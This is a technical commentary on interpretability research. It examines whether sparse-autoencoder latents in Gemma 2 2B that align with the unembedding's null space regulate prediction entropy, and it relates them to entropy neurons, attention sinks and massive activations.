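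Sun and colleagues almost certainly computed the share of length. Their appendix gives the criterion as more than 0.2 of the encoder weight in the bottom ten-dimensional subspace, and the main text once calls the score $\rho$, the symbol Stolfo and colleagues used for a share of length. Their treatment of antipodal pairs also rules out the signed sum. The two latents in a pair have nearly opposite encoder vectors, so if one had a signed sum of 0.4, the other would have about −0.4, below any positive threshold. When Sun and colleagues chose latents with scores above 0.3 for their ablation tests, they kept one per pair to avoid redundancy, which would have been unnecessary if only one could qualify. The absolute value of the sum would also treat the two latents alike, but it would not be a share of length and would still depend on the arbitrary signs.

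The second version of the paper still gives the signed sum and does not link to the analysis code, so the point remains an inference. The score is simple to recompute because the model's weights and the SAE are public.

Anyone recomputing the score would also have to decide whether to fold the final normalization's gain into the unembedding first. The SAE's encoder reads the residual stream before the gain rescales its coordinates, so encoder vectors are in the same space as the folded matrix's singular directions. The raw matrix's singular directions are in the space after the gain. If the gain differs much between coordinates, comparing an encoder vector with them could give a misleading score. Sun and colleagues do not state whether they folded the gain into the unembedding.

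### How much a score of 0.2 requires

A score of 0.2 is three times the chance level, but it is still weak alignment. Squared lengths show more clearly how the encoder vector divides between the null space and everything else, because squared lengths along perpendicular directions add up to the vector's total squared length.

| Share of length $\alpha$ | Share of squared length | Angle to the null space |
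|---|---|---|
| 0.066 (typical random vector) | 0.4% | 86° |
| 0.2 (threshold for "aligned") | 4% | 78° |
| 0.3 (threshold for the ablation tests) | 9% | 73° |
| 0.71 | 50% | 45° |
| 0.95 | 90% | 18° |

A latent just above the threshold has 96% of its squared encoder length outside the null space, whereas the six entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into it.

Even so, a latent with a low score may respond mainly to the null space, because its input also depends on how much the residual stream varies along each direction. Suppose that $\alpha=0.2$ and that the stream's standard deviation along the null-space part of the encoder vector is $r$ times its standard deviation along the rest. If the two parts vary independently, the null space accounts for a share

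$$\frac{0.04\,r^2}{0.04\,r^2+0.96}$$

of the variance in the latent's input. This is 4% for $r=1$, about half for $r=5$ and 81% for $r=10$. In Xu's study of other models, the bottom 5% of directions held at most 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 3 and a share of just over a quarter. The ten directions in Gemma 2 2B may hold more. Recording the two parts of each latent's input on ordinary text would settle the matter, but the alignment score comes from the weights alone.

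The low threshold also means that many aligned latents could reflect only a few null-space signals. About 45 dense latents are aligned, and if nearly all of them come in antipodal pairs, they lie along about 23 lines. Ten such pairs would be enough to describe every vector in a ten-dimensional space. A single null direction could even be split equally among 25 perpendicular lines, each of which would then score exactly $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$.

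That extreme case is unlikely, but we should expect some mixing, since SAE training does little to separate signals that are nearly always present. If one signal lies in the null space and another outside it, a dictionary that matches them has one aligned pair and one unaligned pair. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees describes the same two signals with two pairs that both score 0.71, which doubles the count of aligned latents without any change to the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that individual dense latents also vary between training runs, so the count could well differ in another SAE trained on the same layer.

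A comparison of whole subspaces would avoid this problem. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of the dense latents' subspace, the share of the null space that it contains is

$$\frac{1}{10}\,\|Q^\top V_0\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This number does not depend on how the SAE divides the subspace between latents. For a random subspace of fifty dimensions it would be about 2%. A value near 100% would mean that the dense latents describe the whole null space, which the counts of aligned latents cannot establish.

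### Reading, reconstructing and writing

The alignment score is based on a latent's encoder vector, which sets the direction the latent reads from. What the latent reconstructs depends on its decoder vector, and the direction a neuron writes to depends on its output weights. The share of a vector's length that lies in the null space can differ across these three vectors, and one share does not determine the others.

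Encoder and decoder vectors differ partly because features interfere with one another. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* suggests that the decoder is closer to a feature's true direction, while the encoder is the best projection for detecting the feature despite interference from others. Suppose feature A adds multiples of $(1,0)$ to the stream and feature B adds multiples of $(0.6,0.8)$, where the second coordinate lies in the null space. A latent cannot measure A from the first coordinate alone, because B also contributes to it. The encoder vector $(1,-0.75)$ cancels B exactly, since $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$. This vector's alignment score is 0.6, although feature A has no component in the null space.

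A latent can therefore count as aligned because it corrects for something in the null space, even though it describes something else. How often this happens at layer 25 is unknown, but the encoder and decoder vectors differ considerably in SAEs of this kind. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page of statistics about the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12, plots cosine similarities between the two vectors from about 0.3 to 0.9. Even at 0.9, the vectors are 26 degrees apart, so a latent with an encoder share of 0.2 could have a decoder share anywhere between 0 and 0.61. At 0.3, its decoder could be perpendicular to the null space or almost entirely inside it.

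The choice between encoder and decoder vectors matters for the claim that dense latents exist to reconstruct the null space. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan reported that dense latents reconstruct a subspace of the unembedding connected with internal computation, and Sun and colleagues hypothesised that the SAE allocates some dense latents specifically to reconstructing it. A direct test would use decoder vectors. The encoder scores support the hypothesis indirectly, to the extent that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions. The choice also affects the ablation tests, because Sun and colleagues selected latents by their encoder vectors and then ablated the stream along their decoder vectors.

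A decoder vector in the null space describes a component of the final residual stream, but that component may come from last-layer neurons, attention blocks or much earlier layers. Comparing decoder vectors with the output weights of individual neurons would show which neurons could have written the component, and measuring those neurons' contributions on text would show how much of it they supply. Sun and colleagues did neither, so high alignment scores do not establish that the latents track the activity of entropy neurons.

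### Why an SAE describes directions that barely affect the logits

An SAE would probably learn latents for the null space even if the model made no use of it. The reconstruction error splits into a part inside the null space and a part outside it. If $P_0=V_0V_0^\top$ projects a vector onto the null space,

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2=\|P_0(x-\hat x)\|^2+\|(I-P_0)(x-\hat x)\|^2.$$

The unembedding does not appear in this expression, so an error of length 1 in the null space adds as much to the loss as an error of length 1 along the direction that moves the logits most. A latent can therefore reduce the reconstruction error by more than its sparsity penalty, whether or not the model's prediction depends on what the latent represents.

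Sun and colleagues based their hypothesis on the large share of the residual stream's norm that lies in the null space. But a large norm does not quite explain why the SAE would need latents there, because the SAE also adds a decoder bias to every reconstruction without activating any latents. If the stream's component along a null direction were 50 on every token, the bias could supply it and the SAE would need no latent there. If the component varied between 40 and 60, the bias could supply 50 and leave a remainder between −10 and 10. An antipodal pair of latents could reconstruct this remainder, and both would be dense if large remainders of both signs were common.

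Some dense latents seem to adjust the amount of a component that is usually present. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose decoder vectors are nearly parallel or antiparallel to their layer's decoder bias. They do not report whether these are the latents that align with the null space, or how much of the layer 25 bias lies in the null space.

The alignment result is therefore good evidence that the residual stream varies a lot in or near the null space, but weak evidence that the model uses this variation. Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activation vectors would help test whether it does. Such an SAE would gain almost nothing from describing a null-space component unless that component affected the prediction by some other route, such as the normalization scale. Finding dense latents aligned with the null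 space in this SAE too would therefore be much stronger evidence that the model uses them.

### Under-trained tokens

Sun and colleagues found that aligned latents were harder to interpret than other dense latents when they looked at the tokens on which the latents are active. Lists of promoted tokens identify alphabet latents but help little with aligned latents, whose lists consist mostly of uninterpretable, under-trained tokens.

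An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that a model rarely or never saw in training. Developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, often using different text, so it can include strings that hardly occur in the training data. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic methods for detecting such tokens.

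The training gradient suggests why these tokens might stand out in the null space. For a normalized final vector $u$, the gradient of the loss with respect to token $t$'s row in the unembedding is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-y_t)\,u,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Training moves each row against its gradient. The row of a token that occurs in the text moves towards $u$ when the token is correct and away from $u$ when it is not. The row of a token that never occurs only moves away. All such rows therefore move in similar directions, and if the final vectors usually have a large component in the null space, part of that movement is along the null space.

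A direction that distinguishes only these rows from the rest can still have a small singular value. Suppose 500 of Gemma 2's 256,128 rows have a component of 0.1 along some direction and the rest have none. The direction's singular value would be about 2.2, compared with about 51 if every row had a component of 0.1 or −0.1, in equal numbers. This explanation fits the promoted tokens, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

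In any case, the lists are poor evidence of what aligned latents do, because they rank tokens by how much each logit rises, and even the top entries may rise very little. Most under-trained tokens also have tiny probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a billion raises its probability to less than three in a billion, which has practically no effect on the prediction.

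The lists provide some indirect evidence about the decoder vectors. If a decoder vector had only 4% of its squared length in the null space, the other 96% would normally determine which logits rise most, and the top tokens would probably be ordinary ones. The prevalence of under-trained tokens suggests that many of these decoder vectors have more of their squared length in the null space than the encoder threshold requires, or at least in other directions with small singular values. But under-trained tokens might also have extreme components along directions with large singular values, so the decoder shares still need to be measured directly.

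## Do the aligned latents regulate entropy?

Sun and colleagues describe null-space latents as regulating the entropy of the prediction. Alignment with the null space does not establish this, because an SAE would learn latents there whether or not the model made any use of those directions. The claim has five premises:

1. The latent's direction lies in the unembedding's effective null space.
2. The latent's activity tracks the entropy of the output.
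3. Removing the direction changes the entropy.
4. The change comes about through the normalization scale.
5. The signal along the direction is the one that entropy neurons write.

There is good evidence that removing the direction of one pair of latents changes the entropy, and that much of this effect is due to a change in the scale. The link to entropy neurons is an inference, because no published study seems to have compared these latents with those neurons in the same model.

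### The ablation experiment

Sun and colleagues compared the layer 25 SAE latents that had an alignment score above 0.3, keeping one from each antipodal pair, to 50 latents chosen at random. On 10,000 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, they removed each latent's direction from the final residual stream and measured how the entropy changed at each token. Some aligned latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest, but other aligned latents had almost none.

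Latent 14325 forms an antipodal pair with latent 13748, and the pair's combined activation correlates strongly with the output entropy. Removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, so the component along it normally makes the model less confident. When Sun and colleagues froze the normalization scale, as in the tests on entropy neurons, removing the direction changed the entropy much less.

The paper plots these results, but its text doesn't give a correlation coefficient, a change in nats or the share of the effect mediated by scale. It also describes the intervention both as ablating latent 14325 and as ablating the pair. The difference is small because the two decoder vectors lie along nearly the same line. If their cosine similarity were −0.95, projecting out the direction of one would leave only 31% of the other's length.

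### Why removing a large component changes entropy

Let $v$ be the latent's decoder vector scaled to length 1, $c=v\cdot x$ the final vector's component along it, and $c_0=v\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ the decoder bias's component. The ablation replaces $c$ with $c_0$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ as it was, so the new vector $x'$ satisfies

$$\|x'\|^2=\|x\|^2-c^2+c_0^2.$$

The vector becomes shorter wherever $c$ is larger in size than $c_0$. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, so the logits grow and the entropy falls. For small changes, and ignoring the cap on Gemma 2's logits, the scale alone changes the entropy by about

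$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{c^2-c_0^2}{2\,\|x\|^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z),$$

where the variance of the logits counts each token in proportion to its probability.

This formula doesn't depend on what the component represents. Removing any direction will change the entropy if the stream's component along it is large enough and differs enough in size from the bias. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction to control its confidence.

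The fall in entropy isn't evidence of such a function either. If the bias equals the component's average value, the ablation reduces the average squared length of the final vector by exactly $\mathrm{Var}(c)$, whatever the direction. Removing variation along a null direction will therefore usually make the model more confident. This doesn't hold for a single neuron, because its output can cancel part of what other parts of the model have written, so ablating it can lengthen the vector.

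The choice of replacement value also matters. Suppose the final vector has length 100 and its component along $v$ is 40 on every token, but the bias has no component along $v$. The ablation would shorten every vector to about 92 and raise the other logits by 9%, even though the component doesn't distinguish one token from another. SAE training makes such an extreme case unlikely, because the decoder bias can supply a constant component without adding to the sparsity penalty. But a smaller mismatch between the bias and the average is possible. Replacing the component with its measured mean, as Stolfo and colleagues did for neurons, would avoid the problem. Tighidet and colleagues also repeated their neuron ablations with other replacement values, which would be a useful check here.

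### The random latents are a weak control

The aligned latents in the experiment were probably mostly dense, since three quarters of latents with a score above 0.2 are dense. Random latents are nearly all sparse. The dictionary has about 110 dense latents out of 16,384, so a random sample of 50 contains 0.3 dense latents on average. Comparing aligned latents with random ones therefore mixes the effect of lying in the null space with the effect of being dense.

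Density matters because dense latents tend to describe directions along which the stream varies a lot. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions accounts for 0.04% of a vector's squared length on average. If the ten null-space directions together accounted for 20% (a figure chosen only for illustration), each would account for 2%, or 46 times as much. With a logit variance of 3 and no component in the bias, removing one such direction would lower the entropy by about 0.03 nats through the scale, compared with 0.0007 nats for a random direction. A gap of that size would appear even if the null space held only leftovers from earlier layers.

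Sun and colleagues also combine all 50 random latents into a single boxplot. If one of them had as large an effect as latent 14325, it would supply only 2% of the plotted values and barely change the box. Separate results for each random latent would show how unusual latent 14325 is, much as Tighidet and colleagues could rank their entropy neurons against 100 random sets.

The same SAE offers better controls. About 65 of its dense latents are not aligned with the null space, and these could be matched to the aligned ones by density and by the variance of the stream along their decoder vectors. Another option is to use random changes of matched length, as Xu did in other models. Xu also tested whether high variance alone would produce the effect, using the directions along which the final vectors vary most. It did not in those models, where the high-variance directions changed the prediction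 far less per unit of logit distance than the smallest singular directions did.

Removing latent 14325's direction changes the entropy, and better controls wouldn't overturn that finding. They would show whether an equally large component along another direction has the same effect. If it did, the null space would still matter, though more narrowly, because a large component there can change the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of the tokens. An equally large component along an ordinary direction would also change the ranking.

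### Tracking entropy and regulating it

A direction can correlate with entropy without helping to control it. For instance, the model may represent how unclear the context is, and some of that representation may remain in the last layer after other components have used it. The ablation partly addresses this objection by showing that the component also affects entropy. But two further problems make the correlation hard to interpret.

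The first concerns the pair's "combined activation", which could mean either the sum or the difference of the two activations. Let $f$ be the activation of latent 14325 minus that of latent 13748. If no other latent contributes along the line, the component is $c\approx c_0+f$, and

$$c^2-c_0^2\approx 2c_0f+f^2.$$

When the bias has almost no component along the line, only $f^2$ remains. Both latents then lengthen the vector, and the entropy should rise with the activation of either one. When the bias has a large component, the term $2c_0f$ dominates. One latent then lengthens the vector and raises the entropy, while the other does the opposite. Entropy plotted against $f$ would form a V or U in the first case and a steady slope in the second. These are quite different mechanisms, but the word "combined" fits both.

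The other problem is that the measured entropy already includes the component's own effect. A component that varied at random in a null direction would still correlate with the output entropy because it changes the scale. To test whether the pair responds to uncertainty from other sources, researchers could set the component to its mean on every token, measure the entropy of the resulting predictions, and correlate that entropy with the original activations. If the correlation disappeared, the original correlation would have come only from the pair's own effect on entropy.

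A component that restrains overconfidence might even correlate negatively with entropy. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378 raises entropy, yet on repeated text it is more active where entropy is low. Its activation averaged about 9 in the second copy of a passage. Stolfo and colleagues then replaced the output of the strongest induction head with that head's average output during repetition. This removed the information about which token to copy but kept any general sign that the text was repeating. The neuron's activation fell only to about 8, compared with about 4 when they made the head attend to the first token. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition, and much less to uncertainty about the next token.

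Calling the pair a regulator also implies that the component is large on the tokens where lower confidence helps. Sun and colleagues measured entropy but not loss, so their experiment doesn't test this. A suitable test would replace the component with a constant that keeps the average entropy the same. If the component's variation across tokens helps calibration, the loss should rise, especially on tokens where the model is confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found that pattern when they clipped neuron 11.2378. Until someone finds the same pattern for latent 14325, the evidence supports the claim that its direction affects entropy, but not that the model uses it to regulate entropy.

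### What freezing the scale adds

Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow layer 25, so the effect of the ablation on the logits has a simple form. Before the cap, the new logits are

$$z'=\frac{s(x)}{s(x')}\,\bigl(z+\delta z\bigr),\qquad \delta z=\frac{(c_0-c)\,\tilde W_U v}{s(x)}.$$

The ablation changes the logits directly by $\delta z$ and then rescales them all. Freezing the scale sets the fraction in front to 1, which leaves only the direct change.

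If $v$ lay exactly in the null space, $\delta z$ would be zero and freezing the scale would remove the whole effect. The frozen ablation therefore also tests whether the direction lies in the null space, which is useful because the alignment score comes from the encoder vector, while the ablation uses the decoder vector. A score above 0.3 guarantees only that more than 9% of the encoder's squared length lies in the null space, and the paper gives no such figure for the decoder. The large reduction under a frozen scale suggests that the decoder vector of latent 14325 has much less direct effect on the prediction than the 9% figure alone would suggest.

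Sun and colleagues don't give a number, so it is unclear how much less. In the earlier work on neurons, the scale accounted for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and only 30 to 40% in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Sun and colleagues' description could fit either figure. The two sets of results also use different measures, absolute changes in loss for the neurons and changes in entropy for the latents.

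The frozen-scale result also lacks a comparison with other latents. Any direction with a large component affects the scale, so freezing the scale might also noticeably reduce the effect of a dense latent outside the null space. Stolfo and colleagues included random neurons as a control in their version of the test. For latents, the natural control would be the unaligned dense latents.

Some change in entropy remains even with the scale frozen, and it must come from $\delta z$. Part of it may come from the share of the decoder vector that lies outside the ten null directions. Xu's results suggest that some may also come from small singular directions, which can shift probability between the most likely tokens while barely moving the logits overall. The size of this effect in Gemma 2 2B is unknown. Gemma 2's logit cap also contributes, because it turns even a uniform shift of all the logits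 into a slight change in the probabilities.

The log-odds between tokens would help to measure the direct part. Rescaling multiplies the log-odds of every pair of tokens by the same factor, so any departure from that factor must come from $\delta z$ or the cap. The top two tokens are the best place to look, because in Xu's experiments 85 to 99% of the extra prediction change from the smallest singular directions came from probability moving between those two tokens, or between them and all the others. The effect on the loss was also larger where the original prediction was more confident, so the departures should be easiest to find in confident predictions.

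A more demanding test would remove the division itself. Baroni and colleagues did this in GPT-2, and ablating entropy neurons then no longer changed the loss. To test latent 14325's effect on entropy in a similar way, Gemma 2 2B could be trained further with a constant in the final normalization. If the resulting model still had a large component along the latent's direction, and removing that component left the entropy almost unchanged, then the latent affected entropy mainly through the scale in the original model.

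### One pair and the rest of the null space

The correlation and frozen-scale results cover only one pair, so they can't support a claim about null-space latents in general. Some aligned latents barely affect entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may carry other signals, such as one related to attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content).

However, a component could have a different meaning and still affect entropy. If a direction lies in the null space and removing it changes nothing, the formula implies that the difference between $c^2$ and $c_0^2$ is small on most tokens, relative to the squared length of the whole vector. The weak latents would then describe components that rarely add much length beyond what the bias supplies. Their decoder vectors might instead lie partly outside the null space, with the direct effect cancelling the effect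 through the scale, but this is unlikely to happen on token after token. Measuring $c$ along each decoder vector would distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-2 Small has only six clear entropy neurons, and one of them has by far the largest effect on repeated text. If Gemma 2 2B has the same mechanism, we should expect a few directions to account for most of the effect, so this concentration is not in itself a reason to doubt the mechanism. The weak latents are evidence against the broader claim that the aligned latents as a class regulate entropy.

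Latent 14325 is less certain to appear in another dictionary, because *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues used one dictionary size and one sparsity setting for each layer. A second SAE might divide the same signal between two pairs of latents, each with a moderate effect, so the size of latent 14325's effect depends partly on how this SAE divided the subspace.

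Analysing the null space directly would remove this dependence. For each token, researchers could divide the final vector's ten null-space components by the vector's length, then compute their covariance over a large sample of text. If one direction accounted for most of the variance and lay close to latent 14325's decoder vector, the SAE would have found a direction that stands out in the model itself. If several directions had similar variance, the pair would be one of many possible descriptions of a wider subspace. Ablating all ten directions at once would give their total effect, which can't be obtained by adding up the effects of overlapping latents.

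The measurement would also be more reliable with more text. Ten thousand tokens is less than half of what Stolfo and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, and neighbouring tokens from the same document are not independent. Latent 14325 was also singled out because it had the largest effect in this sample, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Its lead over the others was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but measuring the effect on new text would give a better estimate of its size.

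### Whether entropy neurons write the signal

Sun and colleagues tested for an entropy effect because of the earlier work on entropy neurons, and their discussion of related research includes that work's entropy directions among the features they classify. The neurons and latent 14325 both involve the smallest singular directions and change entropy, and freezing the scale reduces the effect of both. The layers are also consistent with a link. Sun and colleagues associate the sharp change in the dense subspace over the last few layers with the rise of null-space and alphabet latents, and entropy neurons in the last layer would add their output there.

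These similarities don't show where the component comes from, because attention blocks and earlier MLPs can write to the same directions, and whatever they write there affects the final scale in the same way. Stolfo and colleagues studied the first-generation Gemma 2B, not Gemma 2 2B, so researchers would first need to show, by the same criteria, that Gemma 2 2B has entropy neurons.

The obvious next step is to compare the neurons' output weights with the decoder vector of latent 14325. In Gemma 2 this requires a correction for the extra RMSNorm after the MLP, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If $g$ is that gain and $w_i$ the output weights of neuron $i$, the neuron writes along $g\odot w_i$, and its contribution to the component along $v$ is

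$$c_i=\frac{n_i\;v\cdot(g\odot w_i)}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)},\qquad y=\sum_j n_j w_j.$$

Comparing $v$ with the raw weights could miss a real match or suggest a false one.

High cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and an entropy neuron's output weights would be weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it could come from the null space having few dimensions. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.02 in the full residual stream but about 0.32 in a ten-dimensional null space. If the decoder vector and the output weights of 20 entropy neurons all lay in that space but were otherwise unrelated, there would be a 28% chance that at least one neuron had a similarity above 0.7 in absolute value.

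Measuring contributions on text would avoid this problem. The component $c$ is an exact sum of what the embedding, the attention blocks, the earlier MLPs and the individual last-layer neurons add along $v$. Each contribution's share of the variation is

$$q_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)},$$

and the shares of all contributions add up to 1. A single share can be negative when a neuron tends to cancel what others have written. If the entropy neurons' shares added up to 0.8, these neurons would account for most of the variation that the pair of latents describes. A total near zero would mean that the variation came from somewhere else, even if some neuron's weights matched the decoder vector closely.

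Researchers could then test whether the entropy neurons act through this line by ablating them and measuring the change in entropy, first without further intervention and then with the component along $v$ held at its original value on each token. If the neurons affect entropy mainly by writing along $v$, most of their effect should disappear in the second run.

A simpler first check is to use repeated text. Most entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small change their activation when a passage repeats, though not all in the same way. Neuron 11.2870, for example, is strongly active only over the first few repeated tokens, when it is still unclear whether the repetition will continue. If latents 14325 and 13748 record the output of similar neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the component along their line should also change when a passage starts to repeat. A change would not prove the connection, because other components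 respond to repetition too. If the neurons responded and the component did not, the two would probably affect the same normalization scale separately.

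## Other signals in the same directions

Latent 14325 changes the model's entropy, but some other latents aligned with the null space barely affect it. Cancedda had found a signal related to attention sinks in the directions with the smallest singular values in the Llama 2 models, so Sun and colleagues speculate that these other latents may carry a similar signal.

### Attention sinks

An attention head adds to each token $t$ a weighted average of information from the tokens up to $t$:

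$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}\,W_OW_V\,\tilde x_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}=1.$$

Here $\tilde x_j$ is token $j$'s normalized residual stream, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The weights $A_{tj}$ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant to the head. In that case, the head usually puts most of the weight on the first token, which is often a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023, after noticing that models processing long texts through a sliding window became abruptly worse once the first tokens left the window.

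An attention sink is useful only if attending to it does little harm. Cancedda argues that whatever a head copies from the sink should interfere as little as possible with the next-token prediction. Directions that barely change the logits are well suited to carrying what the head copies.

### Cancedda's spectral filters

Cancedda began with a different idea, that models might use these directions to store global information about a text without disturbing the next prediction. He studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". His basic filter keeps the top $k$ of the twenty bands and deletes the rest. If the columns of $V_b$ are the directions in band $b$, it turns a vector $x$ into

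$$x'=\sum_{b=1}^{k}V_bV_b^\top x.$$

He applied the filter either to the output of one MLP or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and measured the loss on 405 English web prompts.

When Cancedda filtered the output of the layer 3 MLP in the 13B model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last band through, so the dark signals are not noise. This MLP adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the first token's stream. The vector remains there through the middle layers, where it attracts attention from later tokens, and the last few layers replace it with a prediction of the next token. In the 7B model, the layer 1 MLP writes the vector, and in the 70B model, the MLPs in layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps.

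Cancedda then replaced each token's filtered-out component with the one from the same position in another text, instead of deleting it. The first token's stream is identical in every text, since the token is always the same and can attend only to itself. The swap therefore left the sink intact and disturbed all the other tokens. Letting the last band through no longer reduced the loss sharply. When he filtered only the first token, the sharp drop reappeared. This is strong evidence that the sink accounts for most of the dark band's effect on the average loss in this model.

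Large deletions elsewhere raised the model's loss only slightly as long as the sink signal stayed in place. When Cancedda removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12 of the 13B model but kept the dark band, the loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. In a text generation test with a prompt about bear viewing in Alaska, the model produced fragments such as "the E, the S" when a filter after layer 3 removed dark signals, but wrote a coherent passage about grizzly bears when the filter spared them.

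The sink does not explain everything about the band. In Cancedda's data, removing the band after the final layers also raised the loss more than removing random directions did, and Xu found the same in other models. Some tokens later in the text also attract a lot of attention, and from about layer 13 their streams are much darker than average. The cosine similarity between these streams and the first token's is close to zero, so they evidently occupy different directions within the dark band. These tokens may be additional sinks or something else.

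### Very large activations

The long vector on the first token is an example of massive activations, which are values far outside the normal range in a few coordinates on a few tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, the early blocks are the MLPs Cancedda had identified from the singular directions. In Llama 3 8B, only the MLP in the last layer cancels the extreme values.

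*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one MLP, where a single input coordinate has to pass a threshold for them to appear.

Normalization connects these activations to sinks. Suppose two coordinates of a token's stream are 1,000 and −500, and the other 4,094 are around 1 in size. After normalization, the other coordinates make up about 0.3% of the squared length. Every token with the same two extreme values therefore gives the next attention block almost the same input, so a head can reliably give such tokens high weight, whatever the text is about.

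Sinks do not require massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7B models from scratch with different forms of normalization. An extra RMSNorm on each block's output reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained almost as common. Gemma 2 also has such extra normalization, so weak massive activations in it would not imply weak sinks. The first-token sink can also persist when heads have an explicit alternative. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which each head could put its surplus weight on a learned sink that was not a token, but several heads continued to use the first token.

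### Use of the context

Cancedda's swap test measured average loss, which can hide a function that matters only on some tokens. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked for such a function by disturbing the dark components of every token except the first. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the bottom 5% contains 205 directions.

In one experiment, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Swapping dark components between sequences across four consecutive layers reduced Qwen's accuracy on the second copy by up to 95%. As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues swapped components from the middle of the spectrum, using enough directions to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. This left copying in Qwen largely intact. The effect on Llama was smaller.

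They also gave the models passages in which one fact contradicted common knowledge. Before any intervention, Qwen preferred the answer from the passage in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components between tokens in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. The same shuffling barely affected answers to factual questions without a passage. In Llama, the preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%.

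The dark directions therefore seem to help these models use the context, though the experiments don't fully rule out an effect from sinks. Kuleshova and colleagues protected only the first token, but *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists newlines, commas and words such as "the" among the sinks in the models it examined. The signal also weakens towards the end of the network. When Kuleshova and colleagues used the share of the stream's length in the dark directions to detect answers that the context did not support, detection worked best well before the final layer.

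These results are a further reason not to conclude from a response to repeated text that entropy neurons wrote latent 14325's component.

### The decoder bias and the first principal component

Two other groups of dense latents may overlap with the null-space class. One group has decoder vectors that lie almost along the SAE's decoder bias, and seems to adjust the amount of a component the bias already supplies.

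The other group is the antipodal pair closest to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Sun and colleagues could not easily interpret these latents. At layer 12, changing the SAE's dictionary size or sparsity did not remove them or produce many more.

Massive activations are a likely reason for the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues describe. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put most of the variance in a model's middle layers along one direction: 78% in Gemma 2 2B and over 90% in most of the other models. In the SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B, two latents closely matched this direction and recurred in every training run. Their measure of alignment ignores sign, so these two latents may well be an antipodal pair too.

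No published study seems to have measured how much either group overlaps with the null-space class. Sun and colleagues' overview assigns each latent to one class and gives the null space priority, so it could hide an overlap with the principal-component latents. They plot the alignment with the decoder bias separately. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the first principal component probably lies largely in the dark band, since the sink vector does. That is weak evidence about the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, because the first component can change a lot by the final layer. In Pythia-1.4B, its share of the variance falls from about 93% in the middle of the model to 11% in the final layer.

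Researchers could measure the overlap by applying the alignment score used for encoder vectors to the decoder bias and the first principal component. A high score for the bias would also make it more likely that latent 14325 and its partner have opposite effects on entropy.

### Why a sink signal can remain after the last layer

The layer 25 SAE describes the stream after the last attention block, so no head can use a sink signal found there. The signal may still be present, because layer 25's own heads may need the sink vector to be in the stream when the layer begins. Only the rest of that layer can then erase it, and the unembedding creates little pressure to erase it completely. Suppose the sink vector has length 1,000 and the last layer cancels 95% of it. The remaining 50 would lengthen an otherwise ordinary vector of length 100 by 12%. This would make the prediction at that position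 less confident, whether or not that improves the model's performance.

But a leftover on the first token cannot explain a dense latent, because the first token accounts for 0.1% of positions in a 1,024-token context, far below the 10% threshold. A latent that responds only to the first token would have to be among the roughly 15 aligned latents that are not dense. Such latents exist in other SAEs. Delisle and Tan found 62 in Llama-3.1-8B that partly align with the first principal component and are active almost exclusively on the first token.

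A dense sink signal would have to appear on the tokens that attend to the sink. A token that gives weight $A_{t1}$ to the first token receives the vector $A_{t1}W_OW_V\tilde x_1$ from the head. Since $\tilde x_1$ hardly varies between texts, the head adds nearly the same direction each time, scaled by $A_{t1}$. *Attention Sinks* (2025) calls this contribution a tag and constructs a small two-layer model whose second layer uses it to select the tagged tokens. Layer 25's heads could add tags that no later layer will use. An SAE would represent them with dense latents if enough tokens received them in varying amounts.

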